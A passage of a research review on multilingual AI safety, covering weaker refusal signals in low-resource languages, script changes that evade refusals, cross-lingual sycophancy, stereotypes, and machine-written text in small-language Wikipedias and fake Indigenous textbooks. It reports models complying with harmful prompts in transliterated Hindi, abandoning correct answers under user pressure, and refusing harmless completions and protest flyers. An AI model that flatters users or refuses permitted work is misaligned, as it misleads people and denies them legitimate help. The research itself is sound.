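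To test whether the signal could trigger refusals, the team trained a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in each low-resource language. If the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, the program added the high-resource direction to the activations. Otherwise, it removed that direction. The table shows selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

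| Model | Unmodified | Classifier without target-language examples | With 32 + 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

The method raised the average refusal rate for harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. Selectivity, the difference between the two rates, therefore rose from 34.0 to 54.5 points. It is about 87 points in the high-resource languages, so the method closed roughly two-fifths of the gap.

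The remaining failures differed between models. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled 94% of the harmful prompts that still got through. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% of such prompts, but the model did not refuse them even after the program added the direction. For Amharic, the classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful prompts, but Qwen refused only 32.2%, so a weak harm signal cannot be the only reason Qwen fails to refuse.

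### A weak signal in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared harmful and safe prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language, they subtracted the average activations of the safe prompts from those of the harmful ones, then measured how much of the English refusal direction the result contained:

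retained component = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100

A value of 100 means the language has the full English signal, and 0 means it has none. The table gives the value for literal translations, followed by that for localised prompts.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
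| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

Half of the 24 values are negative, and all are below 10% except those for Swahili in Llama. Native speakers who read the answers also found that Llama refused somewhat more reliably in Swahili than in the other languages.

Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand the requests but do not connect them to refusal. Part of their evidence is that literal and localised prompts produced nearly parallel directions, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles. But the team subtracted the same average for safe prompts in both cases, which makes the two directions more alike.

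Their clearest example is also uncertain. The main text describes a Mistral answer in Swahili as proof that the model understood a request about stolen goods, but the note beside the answer says the model's understanding was limited.

### How both findings can be right

The two teams measured different things. The retained component compares a language's signal with the English one. It can also be written in terms of scores:

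retained component = (average harmful score − average safe score in the language) / (the same difference in English) × 100

AUROC instead depends on how large the difference is relative to the spread of scores within each group. Suppose harmful prompts average 10 in English and 1 in a low-resource language, while harmless prompts average 0 in both. The scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 5.

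| | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful score | 10 | 1 |
| Average harmless score | 0 | 0 |
| Retained component | 100% | 10% |
| AUROC | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Harmful prompts refused | All | None |

In the low-resource language, only 10% of the signal remains, as in the better cases Oppong and colleagues found. The scores still separate harmful and harmless prompts almost perfectly, as Aziz and colleagues found, but the model never refuses because the refusal threshold is 20 standard deviations above the average harmful score. A threshold of 0.5 would sort more than 99% of the prompts correctly, so a few examples in the language can be enough to calibrate a classifier.

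The example does not explain the negative values, which mean that the average harmful prompt scored lower than the average safe one. If the scores are roughly symmetrical around their averages, AUROC should be below 50%. The two studies overlap on Llama and Qwen in Amharic and Swahili. In three of these four combinations, Oppong and colleagues report negative values for literal prompts, while Aziz and colleagues found AUROC far above chance.

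The tests differed in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Machine translations of the same English prompts | Translations corrected by native speakers, plus localised versions |
| Harmless prompts | Machine translations of the same English prompts | Different datasets for different languages |
| Reference direction | Ten high-resource languages combined | English only |
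| Layer in Llama | 10 | 16 |
| Layer in Qwen | 15 | 16 |

The choice of layer may matter for Llama but is unlikely to explain the conflict for Qwen, where the layers are next to each other. The harmless prompts are a more likely cause. Oppong and colleagues took the harmless Twi text from a collection of translated Twi and English texts, and the harmless Amharic, Hausa and Swahili text from instruction datasets. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages may therefore partly reflect topic, length or style.

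The published figures fit this explanation. Dividing the retained component by the cosine similarity gives the length of each language's difference between harmful and safe prompts, relative to the English one. For literal prompts, this length is 28% to 60% of the English length, much larger than most of the retained components. The models therefore represent harmful and safe prompts quite differently, but most of the difference lies outside the English refusal direction. In the worked example, by contrast, the signal shrinks without changing direction.

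Neither team reports calculating the retained component on Aziz and colleagues' parallel prompts, which would show how much of the conflict comes from the data. Oppong and colleagues warn that their results are correlational and that splitting Amharic into many tokens may distort the activations.

### Resource level and script

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) avoid some of these problems by pairing each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of similar structure and length. They machine-translated the pairs to cover 18 languages in all, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. They also tested prompts in three other forms: machine-translated repeatedly, mixed with English, and written in a different script. The percentages appear to be the share of language and prompt-form combinations in which a model mostly refused.

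| Tier | Languages | Llama | Qwen | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili | 31% | 50% | 31% |

The sharp drop comes between the second and third tiers, before the languages with the least text. In the fourth tier (Yoruba, isiZulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guarani and Javanese), Aya mostly complied in 95% of combinations.

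In the third tier, a simple classifier could still detect harm from the models' activations, with an AUROC of at least 85%, even where the model often complied. This agrees with Aziz and colleagues' account. In the fourth tier, detection was much worse, and in the later layers it was close to chance for Yoruba and isiZulu. In Guarani, the closest language to Quechua in these tests, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped almost completely at every layer. Recalibrating a threshold would not help much there because the signal is so weak.

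The Yoruba result conflicts with Aziz and colleagues' finding that harm remains detectable in all the low-resource languages they tested. Both results may be correct, because matched pairs are harder to tell apart than prompts from two different datasets, and Aziz and colleagues measured middle layers.

The studies also disagree about whether a strong enough harm signal always leads to refusal. Ifebi and colleagues found no case in which a model received an adequate signal and failed to refuse, but they inferred this from activations, using one fixed threshold for all three models. Aziz and colleagues tested this more directly by adding the signal, and found that Qwen often still did not refuse.

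Script also had a large effect on refusals. Llama failed to refuse about 15% of the harmful prompts in ordinary Hindi script and 99% of those in Latin letters, which many people use to type Hindi. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the model loses the harmful meaning before that meaning can trigger a refusal, but their main activation measurements use ordinary translations and so do not test this directly. An irrelevant answer also counted as a failure to refuse, so some of the 99% may be answers to requests the model could not read.

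Qwen failed to refuse 75% of the ordinary Yoruba prompts but refused every one after the script conversion, which is hard to explain because Yoruba already uses Latin letters. Without its tone marks and dots, the text might be harder to understand, but that would normally produce irrelevant answers instead of refusals. The effect of script needs a separate test with text that native speakers have checked.

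### Small open models

These teams measured activations only in open models, most of which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ivanova's, with 14 billion, is among the largest. Outside researchers cannot read the activations of closed commercial models, so they cannot check whether the same failures occur there. Refusal tests suggest that the results may not carry over. Llama 3.1-8B, which four of these teams used, had the largest safety gap of the 13 models in Lee and colleagues' repeat of MultiJail, while several leading commercial models had almost no gap in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

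## Sycophancy, bias and uneven advice across languages

Preference training teaches a model when to refuse, but it also affects whether the model corrects a mistaken user, how it describes groups of people and how it answers moral and political questions. Most of the training examples for these behaviours are also in English, and the behaviours can change with the language even where refusal rates do not.

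### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, June 2026) tested for it in six open models and 38 languages. Each prompt states an opinion and invites agreement. In one, a user who has just started eating only meat asks whether plants are mostly toxic anyway.

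Free-form answers are hard to grade in a language the model writes badly. The team therefore wrote two replies to each prompt, one that agrees and one that disagrees or refuses, and calculated how probable the model found each of them:

S(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | x, earlier tokens of y)

Here, x is the prompt, y is the reply and N is the number of tokens in y. If the agreeing reply averages −1.2 per token and the other averages −1.5, the agreeing reply scores higher. Averaging keeps the longer reply from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply scores higher.

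The 33 topics include entertainment and four that the team calls safety-critical: illegal activities, substance use, revenge and mental health treatment. Each of the 33 has 150 prompts per language. The "zero-shot" group consists of Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which are almost absent from the usual instruction training. The test does not include Māori, Quechua or any language of sub-Saharan Africa.

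| Model | High-resource (19 languages) | Low-resource (14) | Zero-shot (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |
| Average | 27.0% | 36.6% | 48.2% |

Resource level predicts sycophancy fairly well, accounting for 32% to 72% of the variation between languages, depending on the model. The exceptions are Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, which show almost no difference between the first two groups. Most of the low-resource languages in the test are South Asian, and both models have tokenizers that handle Indian scripts efficiently.

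Shah and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer causes much of the problem, but these two models also had more training text in the same languages, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. They also report that language family and script improve the prediction considerably. However, 13 of the 38 languages each use a script that no other language in the test uses, and a regression with a separate term for each script would fit those languages perfectly whatever the real cause.

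The method avoids garbled answers, but its results still depend on whether the model understands the replies. A model that understood neither reply, and had no other reason to favour one, would choose the agreeing reply half the time. The zero-shot average of 48.2% is close to that. The rise from 27% may therefore mean that the models lost the ability to tell the replies apart, rather than that they became more sycophantic.

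The results by topic fit this explanation. Mistral's rate rose by 29.0 percentage points on neutral topics and 28.8 points on safety-critical ones, and the other models' rises were also broadly similar across the two. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a lack of extra protection where it matters most, but a general failure to understand would produce the same pattern.

Several models preferred the agreeing reply for more than 70% of safety-critical prompts in languages such as Khmer and Lao, and guessing cannot easily explain rates this high. The wording of the replies may have contributed. In the team's example about tax evasion, the agreeing reply repeats more of the user's phrases, which would make it more probable under a model that copies from its context. Adding prompts in which the user is right would show whether the models distinguish good premises from bad ones at all.

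### Yielding and not knowing

In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) separate the two causes by asking each multiple-choice question twice, first without pressure and then with an objection from the user, such as that most people disagree. They record whether the model's answer changes. The next table shows the results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, averaged over six large languages.

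| Model | Right, kept | Right, changed | Wrong, kept | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24.5% | 23.4% | 11.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 40.8% | 22.9% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.5% | 16.5% | 8.3% | 14.7% |

Llama changed its answer in about 65% of trials, but in most of those trials its first answer had been wrong. Pokharel and Agrawal count these changes as failures, although reconsidering a wrong answer after an objection is often sensible.

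The distinction matters for low-resource languages because a model that is weaker in a language has more wrong answers to change. Suppose a model changes 20% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones under pressure in any language. If 80% of its answers in English are right at first, it changes 32% of all its answers. If 40% are right at first in Khmer, it changes 56%, even though it keeps 80% of its right answers in both languages.

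Models did not always keep their correct answers more often in the languages where they were more accurate. Qwen answered more TruthfulQA questions correctly in English (70%) than in Japanese (60%), but it abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English and only 10% in Japanese. Zhang and colleagues found a similar reversal for harmful requests, with some models least safe in English. Pokharel and Agrawal tested no low-resource language, so their study can help interpret Shah and colleagues' rates but cannot be used to correct them.

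Commercial models also abandon correct answers when users disagree. According to allAfrica (2026), UNESCO and University College London challenged correct answers about climate science from 15 models. Every model abandoned some of them, and about eight in ten of the changes came at the first sign of disagreement. In a related test, accuracy was 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili. Swahili speakers therefore have more reason to question an answer, but if the model then changes it, they learn little about whether the original was wrong.

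### Stereotypes in English and Swahili

In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for stereotypes in English and Swahili. They made 4,900 prompts by combining 50 unfinished sentences, such as "A … is known for", with descriptions of social groups, then translated them into Swahili with Google Translate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each completion contained a stereotype.

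| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, completions with a stereotype | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, completions with a stereotype | 37.9% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.2, race and ethnicity only | 39.2% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.2, refusals | 169 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, refusals | 0 | 0 |

The overall rates were nearly equal, but GPT-5.2 produced more stereotypes about race and ethnicity in Swahili than in English. Refusals probably explain most of that difference. The paper's statistics imply 600 race prompts in each language, and GPT-5.2 refused 104 of them in English. If the judge counted those refusals as free of stereotypes, excluding them raises the English rate to about 47% and shrinks the gap from 12 points to about 4.

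The refusals were a fault too, because the sentences were harmless and the model could have completed them without insulting anyone. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng suggest that certain English words trigger the refusals. "Black person" accounts for 17.8% of them, or about 30 of the 169. (The paper calls this figure a refusal rate, but it matches a share of the refusals.) The model never refused these prompts in Swahili, but its answers contained somewhat more stereotypes than in English.

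The tone of Gemini's stereotyped completions also changed. The neutral share rose from 19.8% to 40.1% in Swahili, and the positive share halved. The researchers think the model writes more blandly in a language it handles less well. In more than 55% of pairs, the two completions also differed in meaning. The researchers did not measure how often rewording a prompt within English has the same effect, so it is unclear how much of this difference comes from the language.

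Native speakers found many errors in the Swahili prompts, including a literal translation of "mixed-race" where Swahili has its own word, *chotara*. An annotator agreed with the judge on whether two completions meant the same thing in 95% of 200 pairs, but nobody checked the judge's stereotype labels this way. Translated prompts also cannot reveal stereotypes that English speakers would not think of. *AfriStereo* (2025) addresses this with a dataset of African stereotypes, because existing tests mostly cover Western social hierarchies.

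### Moral and political answers

*Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) tested five models, including older GPT models, on moral questions with agreed answers. Accuracy ranged from 86% to 96% in English and from 54% to 87% in Vietnamese. The gap may reflect poor comprehension more than different values, because a model that misreads a question will often answer it wrongly.

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) separately varies the language of a moral dilemma and the language in which the model reasons about it. With English and Chinese, changing the reasoning language shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points, about twice as much as changing the language of the dilemma. A developer who makes a model reason in English before it answers in Yoruba may therefore also change its moral verdicts.

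Researchers disagree about whether these shifts bring answers closer to what speakers of the language believe. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) interprets the variation as a sign that models adapt to culture. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tests this more directly by comparing the moral judgments of 13 open models with those of speakers of six large languages. The models' verdicts changed with the language, but they generally matched people's judgments best in English, even when those judgments came from Chinese sources or from native speakers of each language. Better comprehension in English could explain part of this result, but the result is still evidence against treating every difference as cultural adaptation.

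A model's political answers can favour whoever publishes the most text in a language. Fortune (2026) describes research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers that were friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. It also cites a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state-controlled media in training data. A government that controls a large share of the text in a language may thus influence the answers of foreign models without asking their developers for anything.

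The published tests in African languages are smaller. AfricTivistes' *AI and Elections* (2025) tested five chatbots in French and Wolof with 14 questions about Senegal's 2024 legislative elections. GPT-4o and Claude did best and GPT-4o-mini did worst, but none could take account of recent political developments, and some gave wrong information very confidently.

In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) had experts grade eight free chatbots on political topics in 15 countries, using prompts in English and local languages. The chatbots were mostly neutral in tone. Their scores for balance, meaning fair coverage of the relevant sides, ranged from 3.38 out of 5 in Peru to 4.12 in Brazil. The scores combine the languages within each country, so they reflect how well the models know a country more than how they treat its languages.

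The country a request is about can affect whether a model refuses it, even when the language stays the same. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, used English prompts to ask ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about five countries and territories with permissive speech laws, such as Chile and Japan, and 34% of requests about five countries that enforce restrictive speech laws, such as Thailand and Turkey. The Board could not determine the cause of the difference. The study prompted concern among African specialists, but it covered no African country.

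### Advice on health and distress

The harm poor advice can do is clearest in medical language. *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a Rest of World article by Rina Chandran that gives examples from Tigrinya, which has about nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports that "waters have broken", said of a pregnancy, became "thrown away water". A midwife would recognise the original phrase as an urgent sign but might miss it in the translation.

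These are individual errors, so they don't show how often a chatbot endangers someone. Shah and colleagues come closer to measuring this, because their safety-critical topics include mental health treatment and substance use. Across the four topics combined, sycophancy was 12.5 to 40.9 points higher in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones. But preferring one of two prepared replies is very different from advising a person in distress, and the comprehension problem applies here too.

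A developer of tools for Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin speakers writes in *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People* that what models learn about mental distress from Western data is often wrong for West Africa. The claim is based on the developer's experience and isn't backed by published rates. If it is right, a model could answer in fluent Yoruba and still miss a description of distress that a local nurse would recognise.

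The same error can also do more damage where people have fewer alternatives. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries. Where institutions were overstretched, models had begun to stand in for lawyers, teachers and journalists. Interviewees in these regions were generally positive about the models, and some of their clients may otherwise have had no help.

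### One standard or several

People disagree about whether a model should apply the same values to speech, protest or family duty everywhere. Few object when answers differ because the facts differ. For example, someone in Nairobi needs a Kenyan emergency number whether they ask in English or Swahili.

The Oversight Board argues for a single standard based on international human rights law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing the country's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy, even though the request came from Australia, where those laws do not apply. Other models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, yet wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump and King Charles III. If models adapt to local rules, censorship spreads to people the censor could not otherwise reach. A common standard also gives outsiders something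 to test models against. Without one, a developer could excuse almost any inconsistency as cultural sensitivity.

One argument for local standards is that a common standard reflects the views of whoever writes it. In ITWeb Africa's *Bias in AI chatbots triggers African concern*, the technology policy specialist Faith Mpara argues that Western ideas of harmful content can cause models to treat legitimate African civic speech as incitement or disinformation. Testimony Akinkunmi, who works in compliance, adds that the rules in force in most African countries are often terms of service drafted in California or Stockholm. Elizabeth Orembo of Research ICT Africa, quoted in Chandran's article, asks who gets to define a safety problem. She says large companies concentrate on risks such as bioweapons and pay little attention to discrimination and language failures.

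The two sides disagree about whether the model should write the Thai flyer for someone in Bangkok. Under a uniform standard it should, as it would for a protester in London, and it could add a warning about the law. A defender of local standards could reply that the same help puts the protester in Bangkok, but not the one in London, at risk of prosecution. The warning answers much of that objection because it leaves the decision to the person who bears the risk. It does not help with Mpara's example, where people disagree about whether a slogan is incitement at all, and those who know the local politics are better placed to judge.

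The language of a prompt is a poor guide to which society's standard should apply. Swahili speakers live under several governments, and a Thai speaker may be writing from Melbourne. The differences measured so far are also weak evidence that models adapt to local values. GPT-5.2 refused in English but not in Swahili, and no one has identified a Kenyan or Tanzanian norm that would explain the difference. In *One Model, Many Morals*, the answers in other languages did not move closer to the judgments of people who speak them. People who want local standards therefore have as much reason to object to these differences as people who want a universal standard.

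## Communities that publish machine-written text

People who never use a chatbot may still read machine-written text that someone has published as an encyclopedia article, a dictionary or a language course. Such text is a small part of what a reader can find in a widely used language, but in a small language, a single contributor with a translation tool may add more text in a year than all the fluent speakers who write online. Developers may then train the next model on this text.

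### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers. Its Wikipedia was almost twenty years old when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, became its administrator. Judah (2025) reports in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, an investigation for MIT Technology Review, that Wehr began by deleting almost everything. One article gave the population of Canada as 41. People who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of the articles, and a growing number of these contributors had pasted in text from translation software.

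Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which cites the investigation, describes pages that looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders and contained grammatical errors and meaningless words. The contributors could not read what they had posted, so they could not notice the errors.

The deletions did not end the problem. According to the decision in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), contributors first used experimental translators and later AI tools such as Google Translate, which added Greenlandic in June 2024. Wehr asked for the edition to close, in late 2024 according to Judah or in 2025 according to DW's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026). Wikimedia's Language Committee, which rules on such requests, agreed on 12 September 2025 and decided to move any remaining content to the Incubator, a site for trial editions.

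The committee gave several reasons for the closure, starting with the lack of a community, though DW's short account attributes it to the flood of AI text. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, the edition had barely grown in five years, and people in Greenland seemed to dislike the project. An edition with a dozen fluent editors might have survived the same tools. Machine translation made the neglected site harmful, because readers could mistake its nonsense for Greenlandic and web crawlers could collect it as Greenlandic text.

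### Rules in large and small editions

Other small editions have similar problems. Volunteers in four African-language editions told Judah that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the Inuktitut edition, Judah estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained some machine-translated text. These are rough estimates by people who know the editions. By a different measure, Huang et al. (2026), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, found a much lower figure, putting the influence of language models on Wikipedia articles at about 1% in certain categories.

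Large Wikipedia editions have far more people to check new text than small ones. Evans (2026) reports in *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* that English Wikipedia had nearly 39,000 active editors in one month and the Welsh edition had 29.

Large Wikipedia editions have also tightened their rules. After a vote that ended on 15 February 2026, the German edition banned text written or edited by language models, and it can permanently block repeat offenders, The Decoder reports. A month later, English Wikipedia barred model-written content from new and existing articles. Its earlier rule had covered only articles that a model wrote from scratch, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). Each edition makes its own rules, so the English ban does not apply to the others, according to Tech Newsday's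 *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*.

English Wikipedia's rule still allows AI translation. heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains that the editor must know the foreign language well enough to confirm that the translation is correct. That condition suits an edition whose editors write fluent English but might misread a French source. On the Greenlandic Wikipedia, contributors did not know Greenlandic. A small edition that copied the English rule would also need to require editors to know the target language.

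Even English Wikipedia has struggled to check translations. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes translators paid by the organisation OKA, whose job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week. That is roughly $5 to $18 per article, which leaves little time for checking sources. The editors decided against a general ban and chose a procedure that depends on other editors to issue warnings. An OKA translator who has received four warnings within six months for content that fails verification will lose editing rights at the next offence, and other editors may then delete that person's work without checking each claim.

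### A thousand Welsh biographies

The National Library of Wales used ChatGPT to help add 1,000 biographies of people in film, television and music to the Welsh Wikipedia. Evans, who ran the project, had ChatGPT write only a summary of 100 to 150 words, based on the person's English article. Dates, places of birth and lists of films came from Wikidata, an open database that already holds much of this information in Welsh. The Welsh was sometimes poor when ChatGPT summarised directly into Welsh, and much better when it first summarised in English and then translated.

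Evans proofread every summary. He found very few factual errors and no invented facts, but almost all the texts needed small corrections. ChatGPT repeatedly translated "silent films" with a Welsh phrase meaning "quiet films". Because the same mistakes recurred, he could fix many of them in bulk. He then published a sample for the Welsh editors, who found inconsistent terms and more grammatical errors. He posted the rest only after they agreed.

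Evans says the work took a fraction of the time needed to write the articles from scratch, but he gives no hours and is assessing his own project. ChatGPT probably writes better Welsh than any tool of 2024 wrote Greenlandic, but without correction the Welsh edition would still have gained about a thousand slightly faulty articles. A fluent reader prevented this by checking each article before publication.

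### Invented textbooks

Sellers have also published what appear to be machine-written language books. A series on Amazon offered the "most frequently used" verbs, nouns and adjectives of languages including Plains Cree, Ojibwe, Blackfoot, Inuktitut and Yurok. The books had near-identical covers and cost 45 to 65 Canadian dollars, according to APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book after being contacted by APTN*. Their supposed authors, such as the Cree expert "Thomas Bear", could not be found outside Amazon.

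In *AI*, a technical report from the University of Alberta, Arppe (2024) checked the first entries for Plains Cree. Of eight verbs, five were entirely wrong, two were loosely related to the right meaning and one was roughly right. Three of the first seven nouns were entirely wrong.

| Cree word | Meaning in the book | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *itêw* | be | he or she speaks to someone |
| *mîcisow* | get | he or she has a meal |
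| *niteh* | want | my heart |
| *amisk* | time | beaver |
| *êkwa* | thing | and |

The grammar was wrong as well. Cree marks the subject on the verb, but the book put a separate pronoun in front, as English does. One example sentence supposedly meant "I get two medicines", but Arppe thinks a charitable linguist might read it as "I eat two medicines".

To see how someone might have made the books, with their incorrect translations, Arppe asked the free version of ChatGPT for common Cree words and got similar output. In one answer, it used *oskâpêk* for a bear, a mouse and a fruit. This resemblance suggests that a language model wrote the books but does not prove it. APTN News ran the introduction of the adjectives book through three AI detectors. All three rated it 100% machine-generated, but such tools make mistakes.

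Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor, noticed the problem within seconds of reading a sample. He told APTN News that adjectives do not fully exist in Cree, which builds whole sentences around verbs, so the book's subject was a category taken from English. A beginner buying the book to learn Cree would not know this.

Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, bought the Ojibwe verb book because she collects such resources. In *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern* (Becking), she says learners will have to unlearn what the book taught them and may become discouraged. This is especially painful because Canada's residential schools punished children for speaking Indigenous languages, and many learners are trying to recover what their families lost. No one has published sales figures, so the number of learners affected is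 unknown.

Amazon requires authors to tell it when a book's text is AI-generated. After APTN News asked about the Plains Cree adjectives book, the company removed it and several others. Similar books stayed on sale, however, and the Ojibwe series returned under new listings. Reporting titles one at a time is slow when a seller can produce another in minutes. Arppe proposed that linguists check a few languages in the series and then ask Amazon to remove everything from the same source.

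CBC News' *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026) reports that AI-generated dictionaries, histories and elders' teachings are circulating online as well. In The Cascade's *AI generating fake Indigenous content*, a speaker named Sherbert argues that such material also draws attention away from authentic sources. For example, a learner searching for a Cree dictionary may find an invented one first.

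### Emergency notices

Mistakes in public notices could do more immediate damage, but having no translation is also dangerous. In April 2026, local governments issued evacuation alerts when a wildfire threatened Xeni Gwet'in, a remote First Nation of nearly 500 residents in British Columbia. Phillips (2026), in *As disasters worsen, Indigenous peoples threatened by a ‘crisis communication gap’*, reports that the authorities provide no alerts in Tŝilhqot'in, the only language many of the Elders speak.

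A model has probably seen very little of the language, which is the mother tongue of nearly 650 people, far fewer than speak Greenlandic. An official in this position may still be tempted to use a chatbot, since the fire is spreading and a human translator may not be available at night. If the alert wrongly told people to stay, the Elders who rely on it would have no English version to check it against. Most evacuation alerts repeat the same few instructions, so a fluent speaker could translate and record them before the fire season, leaving only place names and times to add.

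### From published text to training text

The harm may also reach later models. DW notes that developers train language models heavily on Wikipedia. They also use crawled web pages, many of which already contain machine translation. If people publish a model's output, developers can train the next model on it, and that model may repeat the errors in new text that people publish.

How much this matters depends on how much human text the language has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language has 1 million words online, all written by people. Each year, people add 50,000 words and machines add 500,000. After t years, the share of machine text is:

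machine share = 500,000t / (1,000,000 + 50,000t + 500,000t)

| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human words | 1.05 million | 1.15 million | 1.5 million |
| Machine words | 0.5 million | 1.5 million | 5 million |
| Machine share | 32% | 57% | 77% |
| Machine share if the language starts with a billion human words | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.5% |

Machine text overtakes human text after just over two years. Its share eventually approaches 91% (500,000 / 550,000), because in the long run only the yearly additions matter. The same half million words a year would make up very little of the text in the larger language.

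One translator could produce the assumed half a million words in a year. Publishing 20 articles a week, the upper end of OKA's target, at 500 words each would add up to 520,000 words. Fluent editors can reduce the machine-written share by deleting bad text. If they removed four-fifths of the machine-written words each year, the share after three years would be 21% instead of 57%.

These figures describe what is online. The share in a training set may differ because filters discard some pages and developers may repeat trusted sources. But filters such as FineWeb2's rely on word lists from Wikipedia, so a Wikipedia edition full of machine-written text could lead them to accept more machine-written text.

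Machine-written text can also distort the tests that would reveal the damage. Huang et al. warn that if language models influence translation tests based on Wikipedia, scores may rise and model rankings may change. A system could then score well in a small language by matching another system's mistakes.

### Training on model output

Researchers have studied such loops in experiments, mostly in English. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each subsequent model on text generated by the previous one. The output grew steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when the team kept a tenth of the original text in each round.

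Rare words show why this happens. Suppose a word occurs once in every 100,000 words, and each new model trains on 100,000 words written by the previous one. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly, the chance that the word is missing from the first sample is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37

Once a rare word is missing, no later model in the chain can learn it. About 63% of rare words would disappear by the third round and 84% by the tenth. Common words would survive, so the text could stay grammatical while its vocabulary shrank. A small language would lose words sooner, because it has fewer words between the common and the rare ones.

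But web text normally accumulates, and old pages remain available in archives. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each round with adding to it. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they proved how the two differ. If each round replaces the data, the expected error after n rounds is n times the error of the first. If each round adds an equal amount of machine data to everything before it, the error is at most this many times as large:

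1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

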